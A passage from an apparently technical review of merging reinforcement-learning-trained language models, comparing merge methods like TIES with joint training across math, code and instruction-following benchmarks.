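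Sparsity doesn't explain it either, since the runs that Wang and colleagues merged successfully were about as sparse as many of the public models. The starting model doesn't explain it, because the Parallel-RL merges described earlier started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-weight model as DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, and they kept about 71 percent of the gain from single-task training.

The direction of the shared changes is a more plausible difference. Wang and colleagues found modestly positive cosines on the weights that both runs had changed, whereas the signs in the failed 7-billion-weight pair were split almost evenly. The cosines are imprecise, though, because Wang and colleagues first projected the updates onto 256 random dimensions, which typically adds an error of about 0.06. Also, the mathematics-and-code pair failed despite strong agreement in sign.

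A shared training recipe may matter most, because it gives the models similar answer formats and updates of similar size. Wang and colleagues used TIES to merge mathematics and code models that shared a recipe. Accuracy fell from 65.0 to 60.4 percent on one version of a programming benchmark and from 58.9 to 57.2 percent on another, but rose from 77.7 to 80.3 percent on one mathematics competition. By comparison, the public mathematics and code models lost more than half of their programming accuracy when merged with TIES.

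The successful merges also had some advantages. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried several values of λ on their evaluation tests, and Wang and colleagues chose among merging methods by average score. Wu, Li and colleagues mostly merged models for the same subject, while the controlled experiments merged different domains. To separate these explanations, one could train several models under one recipe, change one setting at a time, and score every merge at several values of λ with a generous limit on answer length.

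### Finished updates and joint training

Merging tests whether finished updates are compatible, which differs from testing for interference during joint training. In joint or sequential training, later steps can compensate for harm done by earlier ones, but a merge has no later steps. Two runs may also solve the same problem in incompatible ways that a single run would never have combined.

A merged model can score higher or lower than a jointly trained one. When Wu, Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model on all five domains together, it scored 47.2 percent on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, while the merged model scored 43.3. On IFEval, another test of instruction following, the jointly trained model scored 83.9, barely above the starting model's 83.3, while the merged model scored 87.6. Interference may not explain the jointly trained model's weak IFEval result, because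 only 19 percent of its training prompts involved instruction following.

Wang and colleagues also compared joint training with mathematics-only training on 30 individual competition problems, with 64 attempts at each. The jointly trained model did better on 12 problems, worse on nine and the same on nine. Its success rate rose from 5 to 55 percent on one problem and fell from 81 to 58 percent on another. With 64 attempts, chance alone is unlikely to explain either change. But the joint run lasted 1,000 steps and the mathematics run 400, and they included different amounts of mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show that prompts from the other domains caused the losses.
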